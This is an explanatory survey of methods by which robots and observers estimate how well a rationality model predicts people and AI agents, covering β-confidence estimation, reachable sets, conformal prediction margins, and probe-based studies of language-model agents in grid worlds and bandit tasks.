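Trajectron++ produces a bell curve over a car's steering and acceleration at each future moment. Nakamura and Bansal divide the variance of this curve by β. The belief covers only two values, β = 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged, and β = 0.03, which makes the curve nearly six times as wide. The forecast uses the weighted average of the two values.

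Nakamura and Bansal also replace the map of probabilities with a set of reachable positions. They keep only the central range of the bell curve over steering and acceleration, then calculate every position the car could reach with controls in that range. The set includes a car that turns the same way throughout, so the random-walk problem doesn't arise. Recalculating the set every time β changes would normally be too slow, so they trained a second neural network in advance to cover all the ranges they might need. Using this network to check for a collision takes about 0.004 seconds.

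The tests used two recorded traffic scenes, with a simulated self-driving car approaching an intersection at 21 metres a second. In one scene, a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane, and in the other, a driver ignores a stop sign while the surrounding cars wait.

| Scene | Distance from the stop line when the car detects the danger, Trajectron++ alone | The same with estimated confidence |
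|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 10.5 m | 52.5 m |
| Ignored stop sign | 5.8 m | 47.8 m |

At that speed, the car needs about 22 metres to stop, even with the hardest braking the simulation allows. With Trajectron++ alone, it crashed in both scenes. With estimated confidence, it stopped before the line using less than half its braking power.

Nakamura and Bansal chose the two scenes to show cases where the method is needed, looking for manoeuvres that are rare in the network's training data. They also tuned the lowest β by hand until the car was safe in these same scenes without being too cautious. They don't report how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

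The lowest β also affects how quickly confidence in the predictions returns. If a car does exactly what Trajectron++ predicted, the odds in favour of full confidence rise 33-fold when the lowest β is 0.03, but only 13-fold when it is 0.075. This is because the two candidate values are harder to tell apart when they are closer together. Nakamura and Bansal found that confidence in the network took longer to recover when the lowest β was higher.

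The same arithmetic can estimate whether a person is taking the danger of a collision into account, rather than confidence. In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) use a β that is 1 if the person considers this danger when planning a path, and 0 if the person hasn't seen the robot or leaves safety to it. In their simulations, the person has 25 possible actions. In the planner model, half of all choices follow the person's best plan and the other half are random, so the planned action has a probability of 0.52 and every other action 0.02.

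If the person does what only an alert pedestrian would do, the odds of β = 1 therefore rise by a factor of 26. If the person does something that neither kind of pedestrian would plan, both explanations give it a probability of 0.02 and the belief doesn't change, so estimating this β can distinguish between the explanations but can't show that both have failed.

*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) also estimates a specific feature of a person's reasoning, in a setting where the person and a robot control the same machine. The feature is the person's level in level-k theory, in which a player at each level chooses the best reply to a player one level below. The method updates a distribution over these levels during the task, using a forgetting factor to discount old evidence. The robot then chooses its next action using the whole distribution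 rather than only the most likely level. The method has so far been tested only in simulation.

### More people and faster forecasts

Several people in one room are much harder to predict than one, because they react to each other. Bajcsy and colleagues forecast each person separately, as if the others weren't there, and rely on β to show when this is a mistake. The planner combines the risks by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each person, so two people who each pose a risk of 0.8 per cent pose a joint risk of about 1.6 per cent, which is over the limit.

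One demonstration used two real drones and two people whose paths crossed. When the people stepped round each other, they stopped walking straight to their goals, and the forecasts of their paths spread out. One drone waited for a person to pass. Once the people had separated, the forecasts narrowed and the drones completed their flights. In a simulation with five robots and ten pedestrians, all the robots reached their goals. Forecasting two seconds ahead took about 0.15 seconds per person.

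That is slow for a robot that moves at walking pace. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second and a robot approaching at 1 metre a second get 24 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, point out that this is why earlier demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people.

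This version keeps the joint belief over β and goals but makes its forecast by simulating 8,192 possible walks instead of going through every position a person might reach. Each simulated walker draws one β and one goal from the current belief, then takes Boltzmann-random steps. The forecast is the share of walkers in each part of the room. The walks are independent, so a graphics processor can run them all at once.

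| How the program runs | Time for a ten-step forecast of one person |
|---|---|
| Plain Python on an ordinary processor | 2.493 s |
| Compiled, on an ordinary processor | 0.229 s |
| Compiled, on a graphics processor | 0.008 s |

The last row amounts to 125 forecasts a second. The 300-fold gain that Lu and colleagues describe is relative to the slowest way of running their program on an ordinary processor. The graphics processor is about 29 times faster than the compiled version.

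They then had a wheeled robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room while people walked to randomly assigned places. With five people and 21 possible goals, the system made 11 forecasts a second and the robot averaged 0.7 metres a second. With two people, eight goals and a faster-reacting planner, the system made 45 forecasts a second and the robot reached 1.1 metres a second.

Lu and colleagues' experiments show that the method can run quickly, but they don't show that it predicts people better, because the paper reports no figures for forecast accuracy. They saw near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. Their planner was also more permissive than the 2018 one. It penalises a plan only when the collision probability at some point reaches 10 per cent, and it has no tracking-error bound. They suggest FaSTrack as one way to reduce the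 near misses.

The robot also became too cautious when several people were in the room, because its uncertain forecasts covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues responded by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected standing still, and by resetting the robot's belief about a person who had reached a goal and was leaving it. The first change frees up space but makes the robot slower to expect that someone standing still might suddenly set off.

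People in the room often adjusted their movements because of the robot. The planner model does not account for these reactions, so the robot's confidence in the model can fall when someone steps out of its way, just as it does when someone walks round a spill.

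## What a low confidence estimate does and does not reveal

A fall in β shows that the robot's model has stopped predicting a person well, but not what is wrong with the model. Suppose the only goal a drone considers is a door to the north, and a woman in the room turns east. Her reason for turning doesn't affect the probability the Boltzmann model gives her eastward steps, so it doesn't affect how far β falls.

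| Why she goes east | What she will probably do next | What would improve the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to reach a window that isn't on the list | Keep going east, then stop | A longer list of goals |
| She wrongly believes the door is in the east wall | Go east until she sees the wall, then turn north | A model of her beliefs |
| She always takes the long way round, out of habit | Go east, then north along the wall | A model of her habit |
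| She is wandering about while talking on the phone | Go in any direction | Nothing |

At β = 0 the drone assigns equal probability to every direction, which is a good forecast only in the last case. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even unlimited data can't fully separate a bias from an unusual preference. The drone has a more basic problem because it has reduced all its observations to a single number.

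### Learning less from input the robot can't explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same estimate to a robot arm that learns what a person wants. The arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. Its hypothesis space covers three features of a path: its efficiency, its closeness to the table, and its distance from the laptop. The robot holds a joint belief over 19 ways of weighting these features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

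Twelve people guided the arm by hand in four tests.

| What people tried to do | Was it in the hypothesis space? | The robot's belief after all 12 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights, fairly high β |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear weights, lowest β |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Low β, with some support for "avoid the laptop" |
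| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Correct weights, fairly high β |

Single demonstrations were less reliable. In the third test, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and one such path made the robot confident that the person cared about the laptop. In the fourth, the best path by the robot's formula lowers the cup to table height at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure about a goal it could represent.

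Bobu and colleagues consider false confidence the most serious limitation of their method. The more goals a hypothesis space contains, the more likely one of them is to fit a single demonstration by accident, and only plentiful and varied input can expose the mistake. They also acknowledge that their method can't determine whether the right goal is missing or the Boltzmann model is wrong.

People can also correct the arm by pushing it while it works. The robot has to respond almost immediately, so it uses a quicker estimate:

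β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the push, k is its number of dimensions, and λ is how much the person is assumed to mind the effort. u\* is the weakest push that would have changed the features the robot considers by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes the arm straight down, which is efficient, so β is high. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower the arm a little, but a much weaker push would have lowered it as much, so β is low. The less likely it is that the push concerned a feature in the robot's hypothesis space, the more the robot reduces its usual change of weights. The researchers estimated how β relates to that probability using pushes from 12 other people, whom they had told what to correct.

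In the final study, 12 participants corrected the arm in four tasks, each with two versions of the robot. One version estimated β and the other learned fully from every push. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair.

When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β had less regret (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at doing the task or understanding what they wanted. Ignoring a push it cannot explain keeps the robot from learning something false, but a person who wants the cup upright still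 has to hold it that way. The sample was small, with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) describes a robot that helps a person carry out a task. If β is below a threshold for every goal on the list, the robot concludes that a goal is missing, learns a new one and adds it. This works if the woman wants the window, but if she wants the door and is mistaken about where it is, the robot adds a goal she doesn't have.

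### What the spread-out forecast costs

To see what low confidence does to a forecast, suppose the woman walks steadily east to the window. Because the door is far away, the drone's model assumes that a sideways step is worth 1 less to her than a step north, and that a step south is worth 2 less. The drone initially assigns equal probability to β = 0, 1 and 5, and it does not discount old evidence.

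| Steps east so far | Probability of β = 0 | Forecast of another step east | Forecast of a step north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After she has taken 20 steps east, the drone still gives another step east a probability of only a quarter, because no value of β makes east the most likely direction. A program that ignored goals and counted her steps, starting with one imaginary step in each direction, would give that step a probability of 88 per cent.

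The forecast is better than the drone's first one because it no longer gives near certainty to a turn north. It may be good enough for a few steps ahead. Further ahead, as in the last section, random steps mostly cancel out, so a planner with a 1 per cent limit would treat a place ten steps along her path as free.

### Forecasting a set of positions

One way to close this gap is to stop multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) use the model only to divide a person's possible actions into likely and unlikely ones. The robot discards every action with a probability below a threshold δ, treats the rest as equally possible, and calculates every position the person could reach. It also tracks how its belief would change along each path, because that belief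 determines which actions pass the threshold next.

With δ = 0.2, once the woman has taken one step east, further steps east pass the threshold. The set then includes the place ten steps east, because each step on the way there is likely enough on its own.

If the robot's current belief gives a probability of at least δ to every action that is likely for the person's true goal, the set contains every position the person can reach through those actions. The belief can therefore be wrong about the exact probabilities, as long as it doesn't put any of those actions below δ. Before the woman's first step, the drone gives east a probability of 0.15, which is below δ, so the set leaves out her position.

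Bansal and colleagues simulated a person walking straight ahead between two listed goals, towards an unlisted third. A robot that planned with the ordinary probability forecast collided with the person. The set included the area straight ahead, even with δ at 0.2, and the robot that used it passed safely. They also demonstrated the method with a real robot and a participant, but don't report how often either method fails over many walks.

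Raising δ shrinks the set and may make it too optimistic, while lowering δ makes the robot more cautious. The set can also become uninformative. After five steps east, for example, all four directions have a probability above 0.2, so the drone can't rule out any next step.

### Detection delay and false alarms

A robot can respond to a poor model only after it has seen enough unexpected steps. Suppose a corridor walker either follows the model with β = 1, taking the wrong direction 12 per cent of the time, or moves at random. The robot starts by treating the two as equally likely and raises an alarm once the probability of random movement reaches 90 per cent. After 20 steps in the expected direction, the walker turns round. The table shows how the fading rate ε from the last section affects the delay before the alarm.

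| Fading rate ε | Odd steps in a row before the alarm | How often a walker who follows the model sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Practically never |
| 0.01 | 5 | At least once in 47,000 steps on average |
| 0.1 | 4 | At least once in 5,600 steps on average |
| 0.2 | 3 | At least once in 670 steps on average |

The last column counts only unbroken runs of odd steps, but scattered odd steps can also trigger the alarm, so the true rates are higher. At two steps a second, 670 steps take less than six minutes, and each false alarm makes the robot needlessly cautious. Without fading, it would take 18 odd steps to raise the alarm after 40 expected ones.

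Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculate such delays for realistic surroundings. They treat the learning robot as a dynamical system, like a vehicle that someone steers. The state z combines the person's position with the robot's belief, and the person's actions u do the steering. Working backwards from a final time, they calculate how close the system can get to a target such as "90 per cent sure that β = 0":

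V(z, t) = min{ l(z), min over u of V(f(z, u), t + Δt) }

The function f applies the same action to both the position and the belief, and l(z) measures the distance to the target, which is zero or negative once the system is there. The shortest possible delay is the earliest time at which V can reach zero. Replacing the minimum over u with a maximum gives the longest delay, which occurs when the person reveals as little as possible.

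In one application of the method, a robot expects a person walking in a bookshop to head for the door. The robot's belief covers two values of β, 0 and 1, and it receives a new observation about every 0.45 seconds. If it starts with equal odds on the two values, the shortest time it needs to become 90 per cent sure that its model has failed ranges from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations. At 0.6 metres a second, the person walks about 0.5 to 1.6 metres in that time.

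The delay before the mismatch shows depends on the floor plan. Near the door, a person has room to walk directly away from it, which shows at once that the model is wrong. In a cramped corner, the delay is longer because every free path could lead to the door or elsewhere. The delay is also longer when the robot starts with more confidence in its model. These are the shortest possible delays, so an ordinary person may take much longer to reveal the mismatch, and someone whose unlisted goal is beside the door may never reveal it.

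Regaining confidence takes time too. In an example by Bansal and colleagues, a robot is initially 90 per cent sure that a person moves at random, but the person walks almost straight. The robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90 per cent sure of this, depending on how much the person's path wavers.

A planner can use the longest delay in identifying another driver's intention to decide how long to wait before committing to a plan. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a self-driving car turning left at a junction while an oncoming car either goes straight on or turns left. The self-driving car first follows a path that is safe in both cases, then commits to one of two plans. Each plan is safe only if the car has identified the other driver's intention by then.

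| When the car commits to one plan | Starting belief about the other driver | Distance left to the car's goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| After 0.33 s, a rule of thumb | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| After 0.33 s, a rule of thumb | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| After the longest calculated delay | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| After the longest calculated delay | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

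A negative gap means a collision. Committing after the calculated delay kept the cars apart on average and got the car closer to its goal than guarding against both possibilities throughout. The standard deviations of the gaps were between 0.77 and 0.88 metres, so the averages don't show that every run was safe. The calculation also depends on the Boltzmann model it analyses. It assumes the other driver only makes moves that the model gives a probability of at least 0.27, given the driver's true intention, because a driver who could do anything might hide that intention indefinitely.

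The same approach can show how easily a robot becomes confident of something false. In the corridor, a walker who wants B takes two left steps in a row 1.4 per cent of the time, and those steps leave the observer nearly certain that the walker wants A.

### Error bounds without a goal model

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from a predictor's past errors, so it needs no theory of what people want or how well they plan. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the standard version. An engineer takes any predictor, applies it to N recorded walks that played no part in building it, and notes the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions during each walk. After sorting these N errors from smallest to largest, the engineer takes as the margin r the error at position

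k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the acceptable failure rate. The guarantee is then

P(a new person stays within r of the predicted path throughout) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 recorded walks and α = 0.05, r is the 95th smallest error. If that is 0.8 metres, the robot adds 0.8 metres to its usual safety distance from the predicted path. The bound covers the whole path, whereas the planner of Fisac and colleagues applies its 1 per cent limit to each moment separately. A 1 per cent failure rate for the whole path would require at least 99 walks. Fisac and colleagues recorded 48, which could support a rate of about 2 per cent at best.

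The guarantee holds whether the predictor is good or bad, although a bad one produces a margin too wide to be useful. Its main condition is exchangeability, which means that the recorded walks and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Independent walks by people from the same population under the same conditions are exchangeable, but a new coffee spill on the floor changes those conditions and breaks exchangeability.

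The guarantee is also an average over people. If one person in 25 heads for the unlisted window, a drone could be wrong about all of those people and still meet the 95 per cent guarantee. The margin doesn't widen when one walker starts to behave oddly, whereas an estimate of β responds to that walker within a few steps. A robot could combine the two, because the margin can be calculated from the past errors of any predictor, including one that estimates β.

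The average also covers the recorded walks, so an unlucky sample of them can give a margin that is too small. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit this risk with a stricter version that replaces α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/2N), where δ is now the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this requires more than 920 walks.

Exchangeability also fails when people react to the robot. Someone who crosses in front of a slow car may wait if the car accelerates, so walks recorded around the slow car are weak evidence of how people walk around the faster one. If the engineer records new walks around the faster car, the margin changes and so does the car's plan, which again changes how people walk.

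Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circle by changing the plan in small stages. The robot starts with a margin large enough to be safe, records how people walk under its current plan and recalculates the margin. Before adopting a new plan, it adds an allowance for how much people might change their behaviour in response. If changing the robot's controls by 0.1 could move a pedestrian by at most 0.3 metres, the allowance is 0.3 metres. The guarantee holds at every stage if the first margin was safe and the limit on people's reactions is correct. That limit is itself an assumption about human behaviour, but a much weaker one than a list of goals and a value of β.

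*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) recalculates the margins for each plan the robot considers, using simulated people who react to that plan. This avoids the long warm-up of adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the margin after it observes errors and only gradually approaches its target failure rate. But the margins can only be as reliable as the simulation of how people react. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust form of conformal prediction to plan safely when the surroundings change.

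A small change in conditions weakens the guarantee only slightly. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the guarantee falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two. If that distance is 0.03, a 95 per cent guarantee still holds at 92 per cent. Nobody knows the distance in advance, but a robot can check for a change by calculating a p-value for each new observation, roughly the share of earlier errors that were at least as large. A run of very low p-values suggests that conditions have changed, but, as with a low β, finding out what has changed takes further evidence.

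## When the observed agent is an AI system

When a person stops fitting an observer's model, the observer can rarely find out why. With an AI system, researchers can rerun it in any setting they like, read its internal activity and sometimes look up its training history. This gives them evidence they couldn't get by watching alone, since Bellot and colleagues proved that observers can't always tell from behaviour which world model an agent holds. So far, most such tests have used small models in simple artificial worlds, so they provide little direct evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

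### An agent that can see the whole grid and still misjudges it

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b walk to a goal square, one move at a time. The model received the whole grid as text at every step, so an observer would have good reason to assume it knew the full layout. But the share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on 7-by-7 grids to 79 per cent on 15-by-15 ones. It was 100 per cent on grids without inner walls and 67 per cent in mazes. No single β fits both kinds of grid, and an observer who kept re-estimating β would see it fall without learning why.

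To look for the reason, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact about the agent's situation from the model's internal activations. For each square, a probe predicted whether it held a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing. The best probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but not exactly on them. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

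| Wall density (0 = open, 1 = maze) | Moves that were optimal on the real grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | – |
| 0.2 | 95% | 89% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 75% | 48% |
| 1 | 67% | 66% | 37% |

Averaged over the grid sizes, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. In these cases the agent seems to have made a sensible choice based on a false belief, like the gold-lover who went to the wrong box. But the decoded map explains errors best where the agent made few of them. In mazes, where a third of the agent's moves were wrong, the map accounts for little more than a third of the errors.

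The 58 per cent probably overstates how much the map explains. If the goal is up and to the right on an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal, so some wrong moves will fit a faulty map by chance. The decoded map also isn't exactly the one the agent uses. On open grids the agent never made a wrong move, yet 5 per cent of its moves were wrong on the decoded map, so those errors came from the probe. Arghal and colleagues explained more moves by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

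In other tests, rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the agent's performance, so an observer could carry the inferred goal over to those grids. But when the researchers left a key on a grid with no door, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its few wrong moves were towards the key. On another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71 against 76 per cent).

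An inverse planner would conclude that the agent wants keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this association competes with the instructions. The forecast for similar grids is the same whether this is a bias or a preference. The distinction would matter if someone told the agent that there was no door, because a mistaken agent should then leave the key alone.

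### When actions don't follow from beliefs and values

An observer who knew the agent's map and goal would still need to know how the agent turns them into moves. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this step with the same model on a fixed 9-by-9 grid, where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. The researchers recorded 200 runs and, for each of the 3,194 decisions, compared the move the model made after reasoning in writing with the one it made when forced to answer immediately.

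They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They inferred its values from its moves with a Boltzmann model:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β g(s′))

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, g is the inferred value of that state, and β is 1. The model compares only the states one move away, so g has to account for any planning further ahead.

The belief–action gap is the value the agent gives up by not choosing the best action given its own beliefs. Suppose the probes put the agent at X with probability 0.7 and at Y with probability 0.3.

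| Move | Value if the agent is at X | Value if the agent is at Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Up | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |

If the agent moves right, the gap is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2. An agent that knew its position would go right at X and up at Y, for an average of 2.3. The remaining 2.3 − 1.6 = 0.7 is the value of knowing the state, which Okcu and colleagues count separately because it reflects uncertainty rather than a poor choice.

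| | Forced to answer at once | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe finds the agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Value model predicts the move in new states | 29.2% | 45.2% |

Arghal and colleagues found that, after reasoning, the model's moves were more consistent with its decoded beliefs, although those beliefs had become vaguer. Its activations also contained less information about the map. They suggest that the model's activity shifts from representing its surroundings to choosing its next move.

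The last row matters most for forecasting. Random guessing among four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time, so the value model did little better than chance on the immediate answers, and it was still wrong more than half the time on the answers given after reasoning. Okcu and colleagues warn against comparing the two percentages directly, because the immediate answers favoured some directions much more heavily.

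The same kind of value model did far better when the researchers replaced the agent's moves with those of a perfect planner. In a separate test on a grid with four rooms, its accuracy rose from 45 to 96 per cent. The activations therefore distinguish good moves from bad ones much more clearly than the agent's behaviour does. Part of the difference may arise simply because a planner's moves follow a consistent rule, while the language model samples its answers partly at random.

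Some of the gap could also be the observer's error, because Okcu and colleagues measure it with values inferred from the agent's moves, and a value model that mispredicts most moves may have the values wrong. They also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so a unit of value may not mean the same in both. The gap shrank at every β they tried, but changing β doesn't remove this problem.

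Three decisions show the gap without any value model. In each, the agent walked into a wall, yet when asked about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. An observer who assumes the agent has full knowledge would treat the move as a slip. An observer who infers beliefs together with goals would conclude that the agent hadn't noticed the wall, but its answer contradicts this. However, the question was asked in a separate query, so the agent may not have used that information when it moved.

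Changes in the model's preferred move rarely coincided with changes in the accuracy of its reported beliefs. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 came with a change in whether any of six reports about the grid was correct.

The written reasoning influenced the model's choice of move more than the grid did. When the researchers gave the model a grid with reasoning it had written for another decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched that reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in that grid. Adding one sentence in favour of its second-choice move made the model switch to it every time its confidence in the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that confidence was at least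 0.95.

An observer who can read an AI agent's reasoning or activations has better evidence than its goals and beliefs alone. In half of the decisions, the agent's preferred move had stopped changing by about the midpoint of the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder on the agent's activations, which predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time after reasoning and 42 per cent before it. The decoder predicted all of the next five moves correctly in only 7 per cent of cases, though guessing would do so in about 0.1 per cent.

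Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one language model, mostly on one layout. They also note that a probe can show what information the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it, and that the inferred values may not be the model's real ones. They mostly failed to change the model's move by editing its activations, so they can't say what causes any particular wrong move.

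### Agents that stop exploring too early

The grid-world agents could see everything, so they had nothing to discover. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model on a task that requires exploration. The agent has 50 presses to collect as much as possible from a row of buttons, each with a different unknown average payout, so it needs to try the buttons before settling on one.

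With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of them on average, and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent. They did most of this exploring in the first ten presses, then kept to the best button they had found. When the models could not reason in writing, they tried only a quarter of the buttons. This greediness resembles a short planning horizon, because the agent ignores how trying a new button could inform its later presses.

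Suppose an agent that knows nothing about the blue button presses the green one 30 times and never tries blue. An observer who assumes that the agent explores competently will wrongly infer that it has some reason to think blue is worse. When Schmied and colleagues made the agents try every button first, the largest model did almost as well as a standard method for such tasks. Much of its poor behaviour therefore came from missing information, and a forecast based on an inferred dislike of blue would fail as soon as the agent saw blue's reward.

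That standard method, called the upper confidence bound, scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus for having been tried only a few times, and the agent presses the button with the highest score. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of cases. In those cases, it pressed the right button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64 per cent). An observer who read the calculation and assumed the agent would follow it would usually have predicted the wrong button.

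The smallest model had a different weakness. The researchers gave it a made-up history of random presses that ended with one button repeated up to 100 times. The more often that button was repeated, the more likely the model was to press it again, even if its rewards were low. With many repetitions it did so 96 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for the largest model. An observer using the Boltzmann model, which treats each error as independent of earlier ones, would take these presses as strong evidence that the agent likes the button. Counting past presses would predict the agent's next press better.

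Training can change these habits. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, the smallest model tried more buttons and copied less, although it still copied a good deal when a button appeared very often. A planner model fitted to one version of an AI system may therefore not fit the next. The researchers expect their findings to carry over to larger models but didn't test any. Also, 50 presses are too few for a fair test with 20 buttons.

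### Predicting goals from training

An observer may know exactly which reward a reinforcement learning agent received in training and still not know its goal. An agent that was always rewarded for reaching a red cross may have learned to go to crosses, to red things, or only to red crosses. All three explanations fit its behaviour in training but predict different behaviour elsewhere.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a second object. They tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one it reached first. They assumed Boltzmann rationality, under which each object has a score and the gap between two scores determines how often the agent chooses one over the other. Scores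 fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. This standard model described the agents well, although their training did not require consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training partly survived the second. Brown and Young explain both results with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the object reaches a fixed value, and features that the agent learns more readily get a larger share of the increase.

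Suppose that fixed value is 4 and that shape gets three times as much of any increase as colour does. An agent first trains on red crosses, so "cross" becomes worth 3 and "red" 1. It then trains on red rings, which start at 1 because they are red and need another 3. "Ring" gets 2.25 of this and "red" gets 0.75.

| Object | Value after training on red crosses | Value after further training on red rings |
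|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 4.75 |
| Blue cross | 3 | 3 |
| Red ring | 1 | 4 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 2.25 |

After the first stage, the agent prefers a blue cross to a red ring 88 per cent of the time. After the second, it would still choose a red cross about 68 per cent of the time over the red ring it has just learned to pursue. An observer who looked only at the latest training would wrongly predict that it would choose the ring.

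This example uses invented numbers and leaves out a part of the model that lets training on one feature affect the value of another. The full model has 57 parameters, which Brown and Young fitted to 298 agents at once. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order probably matters less than the example suggests.

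This gives an observer a prior over goals before the agent acts, which is the kind of outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs. It is unclear how far the finding extends. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, using one training method, simple mazes and one type of neural network, which is known to favour shape over colour. Language models go through many more stages of training, and their goals may not divide neatly into features.

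### When the observer is a language model

Observers may also assume that others plan as they do. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) describes an AI system that does this deliberately. It starts with a copy of an agent trained to collect food on a grid. It then watches another agent head for a corner while a decoy moves at random, and changes the copy as little as possible to explain what it sees. After 35 episodes, its imitation performed nearly as well as the other agent. But the two agents had the same design, and the researchers haven't tested the system on an agent that plans differently from the observer.

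In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, researcher Ashesh Rambachan explains that people generalise about a language model's abilities as they would about a person's, which fails because the model's strengths don't follow human patterns. Someone who sees a model answer a hard question may wrongly trust it with a related one.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with a large set of human decisions. When the models simulated people or predicted their choices, their answers were closer to expected value theory than people's actual choices were. The theory says that a person picks the option with the highest average payoff. Offered either 30 dollars or a 50% chance of 70, a person who follows the theory takes the gamble because it is worth 35 dollars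 on average, but many real people would take the 30.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer things about people from their decisions. The models' answers correlated highly with those of human observers, because people also tend to assume that others are rational. The models had therefore learned how people expect others to behave rather than how people actually behave.

This finding bears on many of the inverse planning tests in earlier sections. Baker and colleagues, Alanqary and colleagues and the LIRAS study all judged a model by how closely it matched human ratings of an agent's goals or beliefs, so a model can score well while making the same mistakes as the raters. The same caution applies to forecasting systems in which a language model writes the agent model, because that agent model may be too rational.

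Later studies mostly examine how language models make their own choices, which is only indirect evidence of how the models would predict people's choices. The studies' findings don't all agree.

| Study | Finding about the models' own choices |
|---|---|
| *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) | Generally consistent with expected utility, but especially sensitive to bad outcomes |
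| *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) | Models that reason first maximise expected gains unless the task instructions tell them otherwise |
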